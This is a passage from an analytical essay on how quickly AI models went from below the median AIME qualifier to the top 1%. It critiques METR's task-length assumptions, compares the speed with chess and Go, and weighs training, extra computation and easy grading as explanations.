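where t is the time a person needs for the problem, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how strongly difficulty depends on length. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the average on METR's own software tasks, the model solves 50% of one-hour problems and 35% of two-hour problems. METR chose the values of h and β that best fitted each model's results, then fitted a trend to the models that set a new record for h.

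The weak point is t, because METR did not time anyone on these problems. The post's author, who had taken the AIME four times, estimated how a student should divide the 180 minutes. They assumed that the longest problem takes five times as long as the shortest, with the others spaced evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. This gives about 5 minutes for the first of the 15 problems and 24 for the last.

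METR then adjusted these times for the chance of failure. It assumed that a student who would score about 10 has a 98% chance of solving Problem 1 and a 10% chance of solving Problem 15. It divided each time by the chance of success, which gives the total time such students would spend, one after another, until one succeeded. This leaves the first problem at about 5 minutes but raises the last to about four hours. METR describes a student who scores 10 as roughly in the top 250 in the country, although 650 students scored 10 or higher in 2010.

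These assumptions strongly affect the doubling time, which METR calculates from how long models took to move through the range of problem lengths. Going from 5 minutes to four hours takes about 5.6 doublings, compared with about 2.3 for 5 minutes to 24 minutes. If the unadjusted times were right and models took the same number of months, the doubling time would be about seven months instead of three. METR acknowledges that its estimates are fairly sensitive to assumed task lengths, and that the lengths would be shorter if it used top AIME scorers as the standard.

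METR also tried real AIME scores collected from other sources and got even faster growth, probably because results for early 2024 models were missing. If β is 0.6 here too, doubling every three months adds 0.2 a month to the log-odds of solving a problem. This is consistent with the log-odds above, which rose by an average of 0.18 a month on the 2024 exam from GPT-4 to o3, again assuming GPT-4 scored the same as GPT-4o. METR's trend therefore describes average progress over about two years reasonably well, but it doesn't show the jump at o1.

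### Chess and Go took decades

Computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman at chess, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The estimate uses Elo ratings, which chess organisations calculate from game results. A program rated around 800, a beginner's level, existed by 1957. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating any person had achieved by 2020.

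The start date is uncertain because it comes from a chart whose sources AI Impacts could not find. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950. Ending the period with Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 would shorten it to 40 years, but winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue had the higher rating.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that the crossing took more than 30 years. Programs were better than beginners by 1987 at the latest, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017. The early ratings are informed guesses because programs rarely played in human tournaments.

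These periods cover a much wider range of ability than the AIME crossing does, because students have to qualify for the AIME and even the lowest scorers are not beginners. A rough adjustment for chess counts only the part from an average player, rated 1500, to professional level at 2200. Programs gained about 43 points a year on average from 1957 to 2006, and at that pace the 700 points would take 16 years. The two ranges are not equivalent and chess progress was not perfectly even, but the different starting level explains only part of the difference between decades and months.

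Language models took roughly three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics published in 2021, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026). Even counting from 2021 to o4-mini in April 2025, progress from grade-school mathematics to the AIME took about four years.

Unlike AIME scores, chess ratings also have no maximum, so they can show how far a program is ahead of the best person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the best chess system's expected score against the strongest human player in history at 98.8%, which corresponds to a lead of about 770 Elo points. The AIME can't rank people who solve all 15 problems against each other, or against a model that does the same. Reaching the top 1% of qualifiers is therefore a lower standard than beating the world's best player, and chess programs spent some of their extra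 decades progressing from a comparable level to that higher standard.

### Why it was so fast

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) argued that AI usually moves through the human range slowly. Backgammon took about two decades, and the clear cases of faster progress were mostly easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. Grace suggested several ways general AI might differ. For one, better algorithms or more training data might drive its progress, whereas faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go.

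Models may have overtaken AIME qualifiers quickly because the qualifiers differ little in ability. Suppose every problem takes 30 steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. The median student's 40% in 2025 then requires 97.0% reliability per step, and the 84.4% needed for the top 1% requires 99.4%. A model that gets slightly better at each step can pass most of the students between those scores. But this small improvement requires making fewer than a fifth as many errors. A narrow range of ability also doesn't explain why models stayed near the bottom of that range for more than a year before rising in September 2024.

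The new training method explains the timing better. The strongest evidence is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which went from scoring well below the median student to scoring well above in about eight days of reinforcement learning alone. The method would also explain why later gains were slower, since developers could introduce it only once. According to Interconnects, the simplest explanation for the o3 preview, which came three months after o1, was the same method on a larger scale.

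The main objection is that those eight days depended on years of earlier work. DeepSeek's base model could already solve some AIME problems, and similar training had failed on a smaller general model, so the method may mostly have drawn on knowledge the model already had.

More computation per answer can also raise a score quickly. Switching o3-mini from low to high reasoning effort on the 2025 exam raised it from just above the median student to about the top 1%, with no further training.

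Spending can't explain how models passed the median, though. In *MathArena*'s tests, a run of GPT-4o cost $0.26 and solved 11.7% of the problems, while o3-mini at low reasoning effort cost 8 cents more and solved 48.3%. These costs are averages over more than one contest, and prices are only a rough measure of computation. OpenAI also reported that o3 did better than o1 on the 2025 exam at any given cost. Paying for longer working doesn't help much until a model has been trained to use it well.

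The last explanation is that developers concentrated on problems whose answers a program can check. According to METR, benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes it easy to improve on them with reinforcement learning. The AIME fits this description closely. In March 2025, models that had done well on the AIME scored below 5% on the USAMO, where graders have to read a full proof. The median human contestant on the USAMO scored about 36%, according to *MathArena*.

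But models soon got much better at writing proofs. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the following year's USAMO. Students have to do very well on the AIME to enter that contest, so in about a year models passed a stronger group of people on work that is harder to grade automatically. Easy grading may explain why models solved short-answer problems first, but it can't be essential for fast progress.

These explanations are mostly complementary. The new training method best explains the jump in September 2024, and letting models work longer explains much of the rise from the median to the top 1%. Both depended, at least at first, on problems that were easy to check. The resulting gains looked large in percentiles because student scores span a narrow range.

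### How far this carries over to other fields

Several other tests show a similar pattern. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that on some recent benchmarks, models quickly went from performing poorly to beating human subjects, often experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that where AI passes an expert baseline, it does so quickly and keeps its lead. It also cautions that benchmark performance is not the same as capability.

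This evidence is biased towards fast cases, because a list of completed crossings leaves out fields where models are still far behind. METR raises a related concern about its own data, that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in areas where models are about to improve.

Models continued to improve quickly at mathematics with checkable answers. On FrontierMath, whose problems can take experts hours or days, the best score before the o3 preview in December 2024 was about 2%, according to Interconnects. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 40.7% of the problems in the first three tiers and 31.3% of those in the fourth, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*.

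Progress outside mathematics has been less uniform. METR's time horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen were doubling about as fast as those for software and reasoning, but were 40 to 100 times shorter. For Tesla's self-driving software, the doubling time was about 20 months. METR measured that from reports of how far the cars travelled on real roads before a driver took over, rather than from a benchmark.

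The AIME record is a reasonable guide to how quickly models can improve in fields where they already have most of the relevant knowledge and developers can grade answers easily. In such fields, a new training method can take models through much of the human range in less than a year. The record is a poor guide to when that rise will begin. GPT-4 came out eighteen months before o1-preview passed the median student, and the AIME scores of the next few models after GPT-4 gave little sign of the coming rise.
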